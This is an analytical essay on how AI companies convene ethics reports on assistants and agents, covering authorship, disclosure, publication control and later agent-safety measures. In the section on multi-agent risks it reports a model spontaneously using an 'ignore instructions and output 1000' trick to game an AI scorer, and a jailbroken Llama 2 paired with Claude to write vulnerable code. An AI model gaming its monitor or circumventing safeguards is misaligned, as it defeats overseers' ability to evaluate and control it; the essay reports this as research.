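The 2018, 2020 and 2023 joint reports included notes that not everyone involved endorsed everything in them. OpenAI's paper has no such note. Gabriel and colleagues don't include one on the first page, in the section on limitations or in the acknowledgements, and they write as "we" throughout the introduction. An outside author who disagreed with a recommendation in someone else's chapter therefore had no disclaimer to point to. The chapter bylines partly make up for this by showing which arguments each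 person worked on directly.

### Disclosure

Shavit and colleagues make no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Gabriel and colleagues make none on the first page, in the account of the method and its limits, or in the acknowledgements, where readers would normally look. For the 50 authors listed only with Google, the affiliation already discloses most of what a statement would, so a statement would mainly have added information about the other seven.

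Suppose one professor works unpaid on a company's report, another receives a single fee of $5,000, and a third runs a research centre that gets $500,000 a year from the company. The first page would list only their names and universities. Most readers would want to treat the third professor's approval of the company more cautiously, but they couldn't tell which professor that was. A sentence or two about each professor's financial ties to the company would be enough, and would come close to what Abdalla and Abdalla proposed in 2020.

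The absence of these statements isn't evidence that any outside author received money. It is unfair to any author who worked unpaid, because she gets no credit for doing so.

OpenAI has since made one kind of tie easier to see by listing economists' university posts next to their OpenAI titles on its page for research collaborators. These economists join its research team part-time through the Economist in Residence programme, which OpenAI says brings them in "to lead their own work". If the economists do lead their own work, they also choose their questions. Control over publication is a separate matter, and it later became the main point of contention at OpenAI.

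### What an outside author said in public

Three months after the DeepMind report came out, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Vallor and Gabriel together for the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. Both had worked on the chapter about appropriate relationships between people and assistants, as had Joel Lehman, another outside author. The interview shows how an employee and an outsider talked about the industry in front of each other, but it doesn't cover how Google chose the outside authors, whether it paid them or who approved the text.

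Hendrix asked whether the AI industry, or capitalism as it now works, was set up to deploy such complex technology. Gabriel called this a challenging question, said it was hard to know in advance what was possible, and then talked about the responsibilities of the technology's developers. Vallor was much more direct. She said the incentives in commercial AI were "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking", and that a few governments and large multinational corporations had disproportionate power over what happened next. She also said companies' commitment to responsible AI had "waxed and waned".

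The comparison isn't perfect, because Hendrix had prompted Vallor with her own testimony to a US Senate committee from the previous year. She had warned the committee that people were dangerously susceptible to manipulation by "AI evangelists". Still, it shows that Google published a report with an author who had already criticised the industry before Congress, and that joining the project didn't stop her from repeating the criticism afterwards.

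They also differed at the end of the interview. Gabriel said he hoped the report would support a wider public conversation about which technologies people want. Vallor replied that conversation wasn't enough, and that more people needed the power to decide, because otherwise they would have "a voice, but not a say". The report's closing recommendations include that developers and policymakers "initiate a public conversation" about assistants, which is closer to Gabriel's position. But the report also calls for fair public deliberation, so the gap is smaller than these two remarks suggest. Vallor may have been satisfied with that wording, or may have wanted something stronger and failed to get it. She told Hendrix that she thought all the authors were really proud of the paper.

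Some strong criticism got into the report. Hendrix noted a passage arguing that these problems may call for duties beyond those private companies usually accept, since companies owe their duties largely to shareholders. A reviewer who wanted only flattering text would probably have removed it. But the passage is about companies in general, and a company can tolerate that more easily than a claim that one of its own products is harming people.

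### Publication control at Google DeepMind

Since then, reports about Google DeepMind have mostly concerned work on its own models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

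ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* covers the same story in more detail. Researchers had to wait at least six months before publication and get several layers of internal approval. The restrictions were meant to keep competitors such as OpenAI from exploiting the work and to prevent harm to Google's Gemini models. Some researchers reportedly left because of the change, and insiders claimed that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible.

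Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. A company that has found a cheaper way to train a model has an obvious reason to keep it from rivals. Another example is harder to explain this way. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work that the laboratory held back because it showed weaker performance by Google's own models. One such paper, according to ZDNet Korea, found that Gemini did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. Publishing that result would give customers a reason to choose GPT-4, while helping rivals little in building their own models.

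DeepMind also reportedly held back a paper about security weaknesses in an OpenAI model, partly because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. DeepMind answered that it publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy, after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem, and that it had published some security papers this way. It also pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers and contributed to major conferences. Neither reply addresses the paper on Gemini's performance. But the accusations come from unnamed scientists, some of whom may have been annoyed that their own papers were rejected.

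None of this shows that anyone removed anything from the 2024 report, which appeared a year before the Financial Times story. It matters more for later reports of this kind. Work that anticipates ethical problems is most useful early, and a six-month wait would have delayed the 2024 report from April to October. If an author had wanted to compare how often Gemini and a rival product manipulated their users, the comparison might have met the same objection as the paper on performance.

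Employment contracts can also affect what people say after they leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that permanently bars staff from criticising Google. The clause became widely known in October 2026, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over the company's military work. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it had no exemption for protected disclosures, whistleblowing that British law allows. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause.

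Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later, a spokesperson said contracts for new employees no longer restricted criticism after they left. Existing contracts stayed the same. IBTimes UK also explains that the law makes such a clause void to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety.

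That exception probably wouldn't cover an ethicist who said a reviewer had weakened her chapter on companionship, because weakening a chapter isn't a crime and usually doesn't endanger anyone's health. Outsiders have usually learned about a company's review of research from people who worked there, as they did at Google in 2020, so a promise of lifelong silence makes it harder to find out how a report was produced. The article doesn't establish which of the DeepMind report's authors had signed such a clause. The outside authors had no Google employment contract that could contain one, although consultants sometimes sign confidentiality agreements too.

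### Publication control at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier. Since at least 2019 it had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The agreements became public in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Shavit and colleagues also thank for advice, refused to sign and gave the details to a Vox journalist. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released most former employees from the agreements.

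Three of the agents paper's sixteen authors announced between October 2024 and January 2025 that they had left or were leaving OpenAI. One of them, Miles Brundage, wrote in his farewell post that so many people at OpenAI reviewed its publications, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's policies on them, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to have more time for problems that affect the whole industry. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere.

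Brundage's complaint is stronger evidence than one from someone who objected to all review, because he was one of the agents paper's three lead authors and knew the rules from both sides. But he didn't say that anyone had changed the paper, and the limits may have tightened after it came out.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also disbanding Brundage's AGI Readiness team and moving its members to other teams. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon after him. She said in her farewell message that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could pursue the goal of safe AI more effectively from outside the company.

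Steven Adler gave a different reason. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports his warning that AI laboratories were taking a "very risky gamble" with humanity as they raced toward AGI. His criticism concerns what the companies are building and how fast, and it would still apply if OpenAI published everything its researchers wrote. Of the three departures, only Brundage's is direct evidence about control of publication. Adler's matters because the agents paper, which he co-wrote, describes how competition could push firms to adopt unreliable systems, and he later warned publicly about a race among the developers themselves.

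beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, in September 2025. In his parting message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

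Cunningham was well placed to judge. He had been an assistant professor in Stockholm and had co-written OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page at his current employer, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He had therefore seen some of the team's work get published.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. In a memo to staff, Kwon argued that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it should build solutions as well as publish research, because it is the company putting AI into the world. This argument has some merit. If OpenAI found that its product was putting translators out of work, people could reasonably ask it to do more than write a paper.

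If researchers have to wait for a solution before they can publish a finding about a problem, bad news will come out more slowly than good news, even if no manager ever rejects a paper. The agents paper has 36 bulleted groups of open questions, many about problems that its authors didn't know how to solve. Applying Kwon's argument strictly would have made the paper hard to publish.

### The case for taking part

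The best argument for academics joining these projects is that they can learn about a technology early enough to raise objections while its design is still open. Gabriel told Hendrix that people developing a technology have a privileged position because they know something about its likely character before anyone else does. Even an excellent critique from a professor who refused to join might come two years later, when millions of people already use the product and the company has built a business around it.

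The academic also gives up very little. Vallor kept her university post and went on criticising the industry. Without outsiders, employees would have written all of the DeepMind report, perhaps with less about what people need from relationships besides comfort. In the interview, Vallor explained why an AI companion that relieves loneliness could still leave someone worse off, by making them depend on a single source of support that the company might switch off. A company planning to sell companionship would benefit from hearing this early.

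The strength of this argument depends partly on what the outsiders saw. Reading drafts by well-informed colleagues is useful, but it reveals much less than seeing a company's tests, product plans and usage records. Hendrix's interview doesn't mention such access. The DeepMind report cites much published research, which a professor could have read without the company's help. If an academic's name makes a report look more independent and she gets only a draft in return, the company may benefit more than she does.

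The outside authors' influence on the text is just as difficult to measure. Nobody outside the project can compare the published chapter with the one Google employees would have written alone. A developer could publish the outside authors' comments along with its replies, as some scientific journals do with peer reviews, so that readers could see which objections changed the text and which the company rejected.

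### The case about invitations

A critic can accept all of this and still think that the choice of authors shapes the result. Suppose a company considers nine ethicists. Three think careful design can make AI assistants good for people, three think governments must regulate them strictly, and three think nobody should sell them. The company invites two from the first group and two from the second. All four write exactly what they believe and can truthfully say that nobody censored them, but the report contains no argument against selling assistants.

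This needn't involve bad intentions. A person who thinks a product shouldn't exist is unlikely to accept an invitation to help improve it. Lead authors naturally ask people they know and expect to work well with, which may be one reason both companies thank Seth Lazar and Dan Hendrycks. A company can also control publication more easily if the disagreements are mild from the start, because it has less to object to in the draft.

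Vallor's involvement is good evidence against the cruder version of this theory, in which companies invite only people who flatter them, but it is compatible with the milder version. In the interview she discussed artists who refuse to work with anyone who uses AI, and teachers who want to keep it out of classrooms. She thought companies had brought this on themselves by introducing AI without consulting the people affected. But she also said that nobody should want blanket refusal, because it would stop people from choosing tools that could help them. Her position is serious and reasonable, and a developer can work with it, unlike the position of the teachers who want no AI at all.

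### Three missing options

If selection matters, its effects should be visible in what the reports leave out. A developer would especially dislike three options: not building the product, using competition law against large companies, and strict liability.

Neither company's authors give much weight to the option of not building these systems. The DeepMind report begins with 16 groups of questions. One question is about limits on what assistants may do, but none is about whether anyone should build advanced assistants at all. The section on method says that waiting too long would prevent people from asking "what ought to be built". But the closing recommendations on risks to society refer to a "window of opportunity" to develop beneficial assistants, and none of them suggests not building one. The closest are proposals to restrict particular uses and features, such as political uses.

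Gabriel may have explained this in the interview when he said that somebody will very likely build human-like agents if people really want them. That is plausible, but the number of people who use them could still depend on who builds them. The DeepMind report notes that large technology companies are adding assistants to platforms with billions of users. If one of those companies declined to offer an artificial companion and a small start-up sold one instead, far fewer people might use it.

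OpenAI's omission is more surprising. Shavit and colleagues say they don't claim that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse. They also worry that nobody may be able to switch off an agent that essential services have come to depend on. Someone who doesn't know whether a product will do more good than harm has an obvious reason to discuss not releasing it. Yet Shavit and colleagues treat the arrival of more capable agents as something society has to prepare for.

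Competition law doesn't appear in OpenAI's paper or in the DeepMind report's recommendations on risks to society. In OpenAI's paper, Shavit and colleagues say that large firms may have an advantage because they can afford to run more agents and have private data to train them on. For such wider problems they suggest collaboration across the industry, among other things, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. If three developers agreed to delay their agents by a year, a regulator might see the agreement as a safety measure or as a cartel. A company's lawyers may prefer that employees not write about this subject, in which case legal review would explain the omission better than the choice of advisers does.

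OpenAI's paper comes closer to strict liability, although it doesn't use the term. Shavit and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users will be held responsible for harm an agent does even after they lose control of it, which would give them a reason to develop better controls. For most other harms, however, they would hold responsible the party that departed from agreed good practice, which is a test of fault.

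The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how many agents a company will run. Suppose each task an agent completes is worth 3 cents to the deployer and its customer together, but does an average of 5 cents of harm to strangers even with every agreed precaution. A million tasks then produce $30,000 of value and $50,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that took those precautions pays nothing for the harm, so it gains by running as many tasks as it can. Under strict liability it would owe the $50,000, so it would lose money and stop.

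A rule based on fault encourages companies to be careful, while strict liability also gives them a reason to abandon a product that does more harm than good even when everyone is careful. Leaving out strict liability therefore removes another argument for the conclusion that a company shouldn't sell something. There are reasonable objections to strict liability, which a paper about incentives could have discussed in a page. It could discourage companies from offering useful agents if courts overestimated the harm, and small companies might be unable to get insurance.

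The gaps fit the theory about invitations, but other explanations are possible. OpenAI's paper is short and deliberately tentative, and independent academics leave things out too. A proper test would be to ask a similar group with no connection to a developer to write about the same subject, and compare the two lists of options. *Frontier AI Regulation* offers a partial comparison that favours the companies, since a third of its authors worked for large technology companies or AI developers and it still discussed licensing them.

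OpenAI's paper identifies no outside authors, so the choice of such authors can't explain what it leaves out. Its sixteen authors took advice from academics but decided for themselves what to include, and they left out competition law and the option of not building these systems. The DeepMind report had five outside authors, and its recommendations on risks to society omit both topics too. The simplest explanation is that each company's own staff set the limits of the discussion, and that inviting a few academics to write within those limits did little to change them.

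## Later joint reports on agents and who convened them

Since January 2024, a charity, university researchers and governments have also organised reports on agents, often with some of the same people as the companies' reports. The reports differ in subject as well as convener, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a company's control. But the comparison can show whether other conveners raised the questions the companies left out, and what they lacked.

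### Who signed and who paid

Google researchers led the shortest of the later texts. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a three-page article in *Nature*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) called for more work on the subject by scientists, scholars, engineers and policymakers. The three leaders of the DeepMind report wrote it with James Evans, a professor at the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. Evans also had a visiting post at Google, according to the author notes, so all four had a tie to the company.

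*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on helping AI systems cooperate. The foundation's researchers organised it after discussions in 2023 with members of the British government body now called the AI Security Institute. Of the report's 44 authors, seven list Google DeepMind among their affiliations, one lists Anthropic and one Meta. None lists OpenAI, though one had an OpenAI research grant.

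The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, has its own ties to AI developers. Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit funder, has committed $15 million to it and, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, also invested in two early funding rounds at Anthropic. An early page on the foundation's website listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a prospective trustee. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the foundation announced a research fund with Google DeepMind among its partners. These ties don't show that a funder or developer influenced the report, but they do mean that a charity's name on the cover isn't proof of independence from the industry.

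Academics led *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025). Of its 62 authors, only Iason Gabriel lists an affiliation with a large AI developer. Benjamin Lange, another author, lists only academic affiliations here, but in the DeepMind report he was also listed with Google Research.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) has 12 authors, none of whom lists an affiliation with a developer. Most were at universities, but the lead author and both supervisors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its acknowledgements include Yonadav Shavit, the lead author on OpenAI's paper on agents.

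*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is a report by five researchers at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The Australian government's industry department funded the report, which lists the people who gave feedback or described industry practice.

| | Convener | Authors | With a large AI developer | Funding the authors name | Who need not endorse everything |
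|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues | Google researchers | 4 | 4 | None | No note |
| Hammond and colleagues | A charity | 44 | 9 | Grants to three authors | All authors, their employers, and the charity's trustees and funders |
| Earp and colleagues | University researchers | 62 | 1 | None beside the author list | No note beside the author list |
| Chan and colleagues | Research-centre and university researchers | 12 | 0 | None | No note |
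| Reid and colleagues | A government department | 5 | 0 | The department | The government |

The note by Hammond and colleagues closely resembles the one on *Frontier AI Regulation*, but an appendix also lists who led, contributed to or advised on each section. The report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees, but one of them, Gillian Hadfield, was also an author and advised on four parts of it. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page lists her as chair and gives her appointment date as June 2021.

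Reid and colleagues take full responsibility for their text. Although the department provided funding, the Australian government doesn't guarantee the text's accuracy or commit to acting on it.

### Identifying and recording agents

Chan and colleagues explain in more detail than OpenAI's paper how agent identifiers might work and who would use the information. They focus on visibility, which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

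The developer and deployer would attach an identifier to some of an agent's outputs. The identifier could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. Routine outputs might not need one, but a purchase or a very large request for computing power probably would. The designers would also have to decide who can see the identifier and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved.

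A specific identifier could link to an "agent card". The card might describe the underlying model and its test results, the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If victims reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could find the identifier in the transactions, match it to the card, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

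Real-time monitoring would let the deployer intervene while the agent is still working. Software would check the agent's activity for clear violations, such as leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage limit, and the deployer could pause the agent until the user confirmed the action. Banks already do something similar with suspicious payments. A monitor could also combine information from several agents. For example, if the prices the agents set keep moving together, they may be colluding, even if no single agent looks suspicious.

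A deployer can monitor agent activity without storing it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app filter, which can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation. This partly answers the privacy objection in OpenAI's paper, although a filter that stores nothing leaves no record for later investigations.

Activity logs would fill that gap. Suppose a company uses an agent to hire staff for several years, and the agent is slightly biased against some applicants. Each decision may look reasonable, and the bias may appear only when somebody compares thousands of them, so the logs might have to be kept after the agent is retired. The deployer's log would record the agent's overall behaviour, while a bank or website could record how the agent used its service.

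These proposals overlap with legibility, automatic monitoring and attributability, three of OpenAI's practices. OpenAI's paper had already suggested that a bank might demand an identifier. Chan and colleagues see such demands as a way to enforce the other safeguards, because deployers would have to adopt them before their agents could use the bank. If people run downloaded models without a deployer, the company renting them the chips could ask for proof of similar safeguards before allowing a very large operation.

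An agent could still get around the bank's rule by using its website as a human customer would. The rule could also give too much power to the companies whose agents the bank accepts. Users might have to choose one of those companies even if it kept excessive records or its agents worked badly in their language. Chan and colleagues suggest providing free tools for issuing identifiers and limiting the requirement to high-risk services. They also consider reducing the legal liability of people who adopt the safeguards, instead of shutting out everyone who doesn't.

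OpenAI's paper recognised the privacy risk of identifiers. The risk to competition is more awkward for a large deployer to raise, because the deployer might benefit from it. But Chan and colleagues are no firmer than OpenAI in their recommendations. They want more research before anyone adopts the measures, so tentative wording isn't unique to companies.

### When several agents meet

The DeepMind report warned that assistants could make people collectively worse off while each served its own user. Hammond and colleagues develop this idea into three types of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete, as in a market, may collude.

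Hammond and colleagues illustrate failed coordination with an experiment on a simulated two-lane road. They used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One was further trained on American driving rules and learned to move right for an ambulance, while the other was trained on Indian rules and learned to move left. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers caution that the setup may not reflect real driving.

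The experiment still illustrates the gap that arises in OpenAI's accountability argument when nobody has broken the agreed practices. Each model moved to the correct side under its own rules, so if a different deployer had trained each one, both deployers could show that they had followed good practice.

Another experiment concerns using one AI system to check another. The researchers trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on 120 invented documents that mentioned a way to manipulate a language model, which is to tell it to ignore its instructions and output 1000. They then asked the model to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score from 0 to 10. When they told it that another model would score the reviews, it tried the trick about 4% of the time and got scores of 1000, but it never did so when they told it that a human would score them.

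OpenAI's paper had raised the concern that an outsider's hidden instructions might fool both the agent and its monitor. Here the agent itself attacked the monitor, without anyone asking it to. Attempts became more common when the researchers used the scores to train the model further. The evidence is limited because the model was small and had been trained on documents describing the trick, though text on the internet also describes such tricks.

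Hammond and colleagues also describe research by others that combined Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with a Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been bypassed. Used separately, the models succeeded in less than 3% of attempts to produce vulnerable code. Used together, they succeeded in 43%, because Claude 3 Opus was more capable and the Llama 2 model did not refuse. Testing each model alone would miss this risk. Developers could test their models together, but they may not want to reveal commercial secrets to a rival, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests.

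Hammond and colleagues discuss joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. If agents from three companies together cause a $90,000 loss, the victim can claim it all from one company, which then has to recover the others' shares. The victim doesn't have to work out each share, but a court must first find the companies liable. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a court could always do this, because nobody may have intended or reasonably expected what the agents did.

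Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to who can act when agents meet. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents.

For example, an insurer that runs all the agents that process its claims can stop any of them. If it sends an agent to a marketplace to arrange repairs, it can stop its own agent but needs the marketplace's rules to deal with a garage's agent. If its agent negotiates with strangers on the open internet, it may not even know whom to complain to. This distinction is a useful addition to the division between developer, deployer and user, because the insurer could fulfil all its duties as a deployer and still be unable to prevent harm.

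For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who could act, or describe the gap if nobody can. They explicitly make no policy recommendations. They also refer to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries. They say this second edition covers agents in much more depth and finds that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. The report's reference list includes *Visibility into AI Agents*, so the idea of tracking agents had reached a report for governments within about two years of that paper's publication.

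### Different roles and different duties

Earp and colleagues argue that people should judge an AI system partly by the social role it fills. They point out that if a lonely user says they have nobody to talk to, a chatbot's refusal to discuss their personal life would be a serious fault in a mental health app but could be a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

Earp and colleagues analyse roles through four functions that human relationships may serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Friends, for example, are expected to help each other without tracking who owes what, while a shop and its customer are expected to exchange things of similar value. Earlier surveys in the United States found that these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than kinship or social closeness did. Those surveys don't show whether the expectations carry over to machines, and Earp and colleagues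 add that a common expectation isn't necessarily a good one.

The user of a paid AI romantic companion, for example, wants care that doesn't depend on payment, but has a subscription with a company. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered", because the provider is always a third party. The provider's role is similar to the developer's in four-party alignment, but Earp and colleagues draw attention to a conflict within the service itself. Even a company that is completely honest about its prices could be selling something that people expect a partner to give freely.

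Their discussion of hierarchy raises another difficulty. People expect a human subordinate to refuse an order to harm civilians, whoever gives it. Developers can train an assistant to refuse such orders from users, but those limits usually don't apply to the designers, who can change them. So even an assistant that seems to have a conscience might not refuse a harmful order from its designers.

Earp and colleagues also ask whether an AI carer should ever overrule the person it looks after, for example by locking a door to prevent a fall. They consider, as one possible answer, letting people give permission in advance while they are still competent to decide. This would fit the DeepMind report's requirement that an assistant benefit users in the way they expect, but it wouldn't settle what to do when someone withdraws permission just as the carer is about to act on it.

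*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* also returns to relationships, repeating the DeepMind report's concerns about autonomy and dependence in firmer wording. The 2024 report said developers "may want to consider" measuring well-being, while the 2025 comment says they "must invest in more meaningful evaluations", including long studies and randomised trials that assign people by chance to use an agent or not. Gabriel and his co-authors also want developers to acknowledge a duty of care to people who become attached to a companion, and to let users take their data elsewhere, but they still don't say that Google will do any of this.

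As a starting point for oversight, they propose that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule is clearer than asking whether an assistant favours someone disproportionately, and a developer could write tests for many cases. Gabriel and his co-authors recognise that the law sometimes doesn't cover a situation, as may be true when an assistant offers an anxious person something close to a diagnosis. The rule also misses harms that arise only from many actions together, such as overbooked restaurant tables, because each booking is legal on its own.

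### What changes with the convener

The company reports contained little on not building agents, competition law or strict liability, and the later reports do somewhat better. Hammond and colleagues give one sentence to avoiding conflict by not deploying agents, and also discuss restrictions on developing and deploying them. Chan and colleagues worry about market concentration. Neither group argues for breaking up a large company or banning a product, so an independent convener seems to widen the discussion without changing it fundamentally.

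Who leads a joint report may matter more than who is listed as an author. Five of the seven Google DeepMind authors on the multi-agent report were advisers, the group that Hammond and colleagues rank last by size of contribution. Alan Chan, from outside the companies, led the section on governance, and Gabriel advised on it. The DeepMind report had the opposite arrangement. Two of its outside authors, Matija Franklin and Joel Lehman, also worked on the multi-agent report, so both conveners had access to some of the same people.

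None of the arrangements gives readers a good record of disagreement. The appendix by Hammond and colleagues shows who wrote about liability but not whether another author objected. Earp and colleagues give opposing views on some questions, such as whether sex robots should look human, and their citations link a few views to co-authors, including Kate Devlin's preference for more abstract designs. This is more information than the usual disclaimer gives. Letting any author add a short signed objection would be simpler.

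Reports from different conveners also differ in which companies they name. Gabriel and colleagues' *Nature* comment names Salesforce and Nvidia as sellers of agents, Air Canada for its chatbot's mistake, and Replika for a software update that distressed users of its companion. It names no Google product. Chan and colleagues note that Google kept some customers' logs for 72 hours in a service that supposedly kept none. Earp and colleagues cite research in which Replika's companions encouraged verbal abuse and hate speech. Hammond and colleagues included the result about Claude and Llama although one author was at Anthropic and another at Meta. So company staff can co-author a report that embarrasses a developer, at least when a charity publishes it and the finding is already public.

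### What each arrangement loses

Independent researchers usually lack access to a deployer's records. If a deployer's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, someone has to review 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them would be easy at a rate of 0.01% and might be impossible at 1%. The deployer can measure the rate from its own records, but independent researchers such as Chan and colleagues can only recommend that someone study whether monitoring is feasible.

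Having company staff among the authors doesn't necessarily solve this. Hammond and colleagues ran their new experiments on publicly available models that were already old. Gabriel and his co-authors all had Google affiliations, yet their examples are public incidents, published research, imagined cases and a science-fiction story. They may have known a great deal about unreleased agents but been unable to write about it. Any such knowledge helps readers only if it influenced the choice of problems, which outsiders can't check.

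A large academic group has a different weakness, in that few of its members know how developers make product decisions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* has 62 authors, including philosophers, psychologists and lawyers who could explain what people expect of a friend or a teacher, but almost none who could explain how a company decides what its AI companion should do when a subscription ends. A charity can bring academics and developers' staff together, but it can't make a developer adopt what they write, and it may need the developers' goodwill to recruit their staff again.

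Among the conveners, only governments could require companies to hand over records. Reid and colleagues, as contractors, didn't have that power and instead consulted people about industry practice. Their report covers interactions between agents and mostly leaves out those between agents and people. It therefore has little on manipulation or companionship, where a company's private records would probably reveal the most.

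## What OpenAI and Google did with the recommendations

OpenAI and Google could follow the advice their employees had written without anyone else's permission, and both later released the kind of product the advice covered. In January 2025, thirteen months after its paper on agents, OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser to order groceries or book a table for its user. ChatGPT agent followed in July and could also run code and read files in services such as Google Drive.

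Safeguards that resemble the recommendations are fairly easy to find in these products. Showing that a company took a safeguard from its report is harder, because that requires a citation or a statement from somebody involved. Showing that the safeguard wouldn't exist without the report is harder still, since a company that lets software spend its customers' money has many other reasons to be careful.

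### The seven practices in OpenAI's products

OpenAI publishes a system card with most major releases, describing the product's tests, risks and safeguards. The relevant cards here are the *Operator System Card* (2025) and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the version of 27 October 2025 has detailed rules for agents. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their safety features, also has an entry titled *ChatGPT Agent*.

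| Practice from 2023 | Later measure at OpenAI | Date | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task suitability | Tested Operator on 100 likely requests and published the error count | January 2025 | Only by running a test of their own |
| Limits and approval | Operator asks before purchases and emails, and refuses to trade stocks | January 2025 | Yes, by using the product |
| Default behaviour | A rule that models should prefer reversible, less disruptive actions | In the October 2025 Model Spec | They can read the rule and test public models against it |
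| Legibility | ChatGPT agent shows a record of its actions | 2025 | Partly, because OpenAI can withhold the full reasoning |
| Automatic monitoring | A second model pauses Operator when it detects a suspected attack | January 2025 | They can see warnings but not the overall error rate |
| Attributability | ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites | 2025 | Yes, a website can verify the signature |
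| Interruptibility | Users can stop ChatGPT agent, and a rule forbids models to evade shutdown | 2025 | The stop control, yes; the rule, only by testing |

Every practice in the 2023 paper has a counterpart, though some are closer than others. For task suitability, OpenAI removed Operator's safeguards and gave it 100 requests like those it expected from customers. Operator made 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. In the other five, which were harder to undo or potentially severe, it sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice removed labels from emails in bulk. The 2023 paper had no numbers like these. Because the sample is small, the true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

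OpenAI estimates that the safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. If the reduction applies equally to serious mistakes, they would fall from five in 100 tasks to one in 200, and someone who gives Operator ten tasks a day would still see one about every three weeks. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the times it should have. At that rate, a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to approve, which seems optimistic given the 2023 paper's warning about people who approve everything.

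OpenAI repeated the confirmation test on later products. The *o3 CUA system card*, which covers a newer version of Operator, reports that the rate rose to 94%. The card for ChatGPT agent gives 91.0% for the new product, which OpenAI says is an underestimate because of limitations in the test. The same card gives lower figures than before for the two versions of Operator, 90.8% and 92.1%. The differences are small, but an outsider can't tell whether the models or the test changed.

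ChatGPT agent did better on the most consequential actions. In the test, it asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, every change to who could open a document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Shavit and colleagues had suggested that deployers who couldn't test everything should prioritize risky actions such as payments, and OpenAI reported results for those actions separately.

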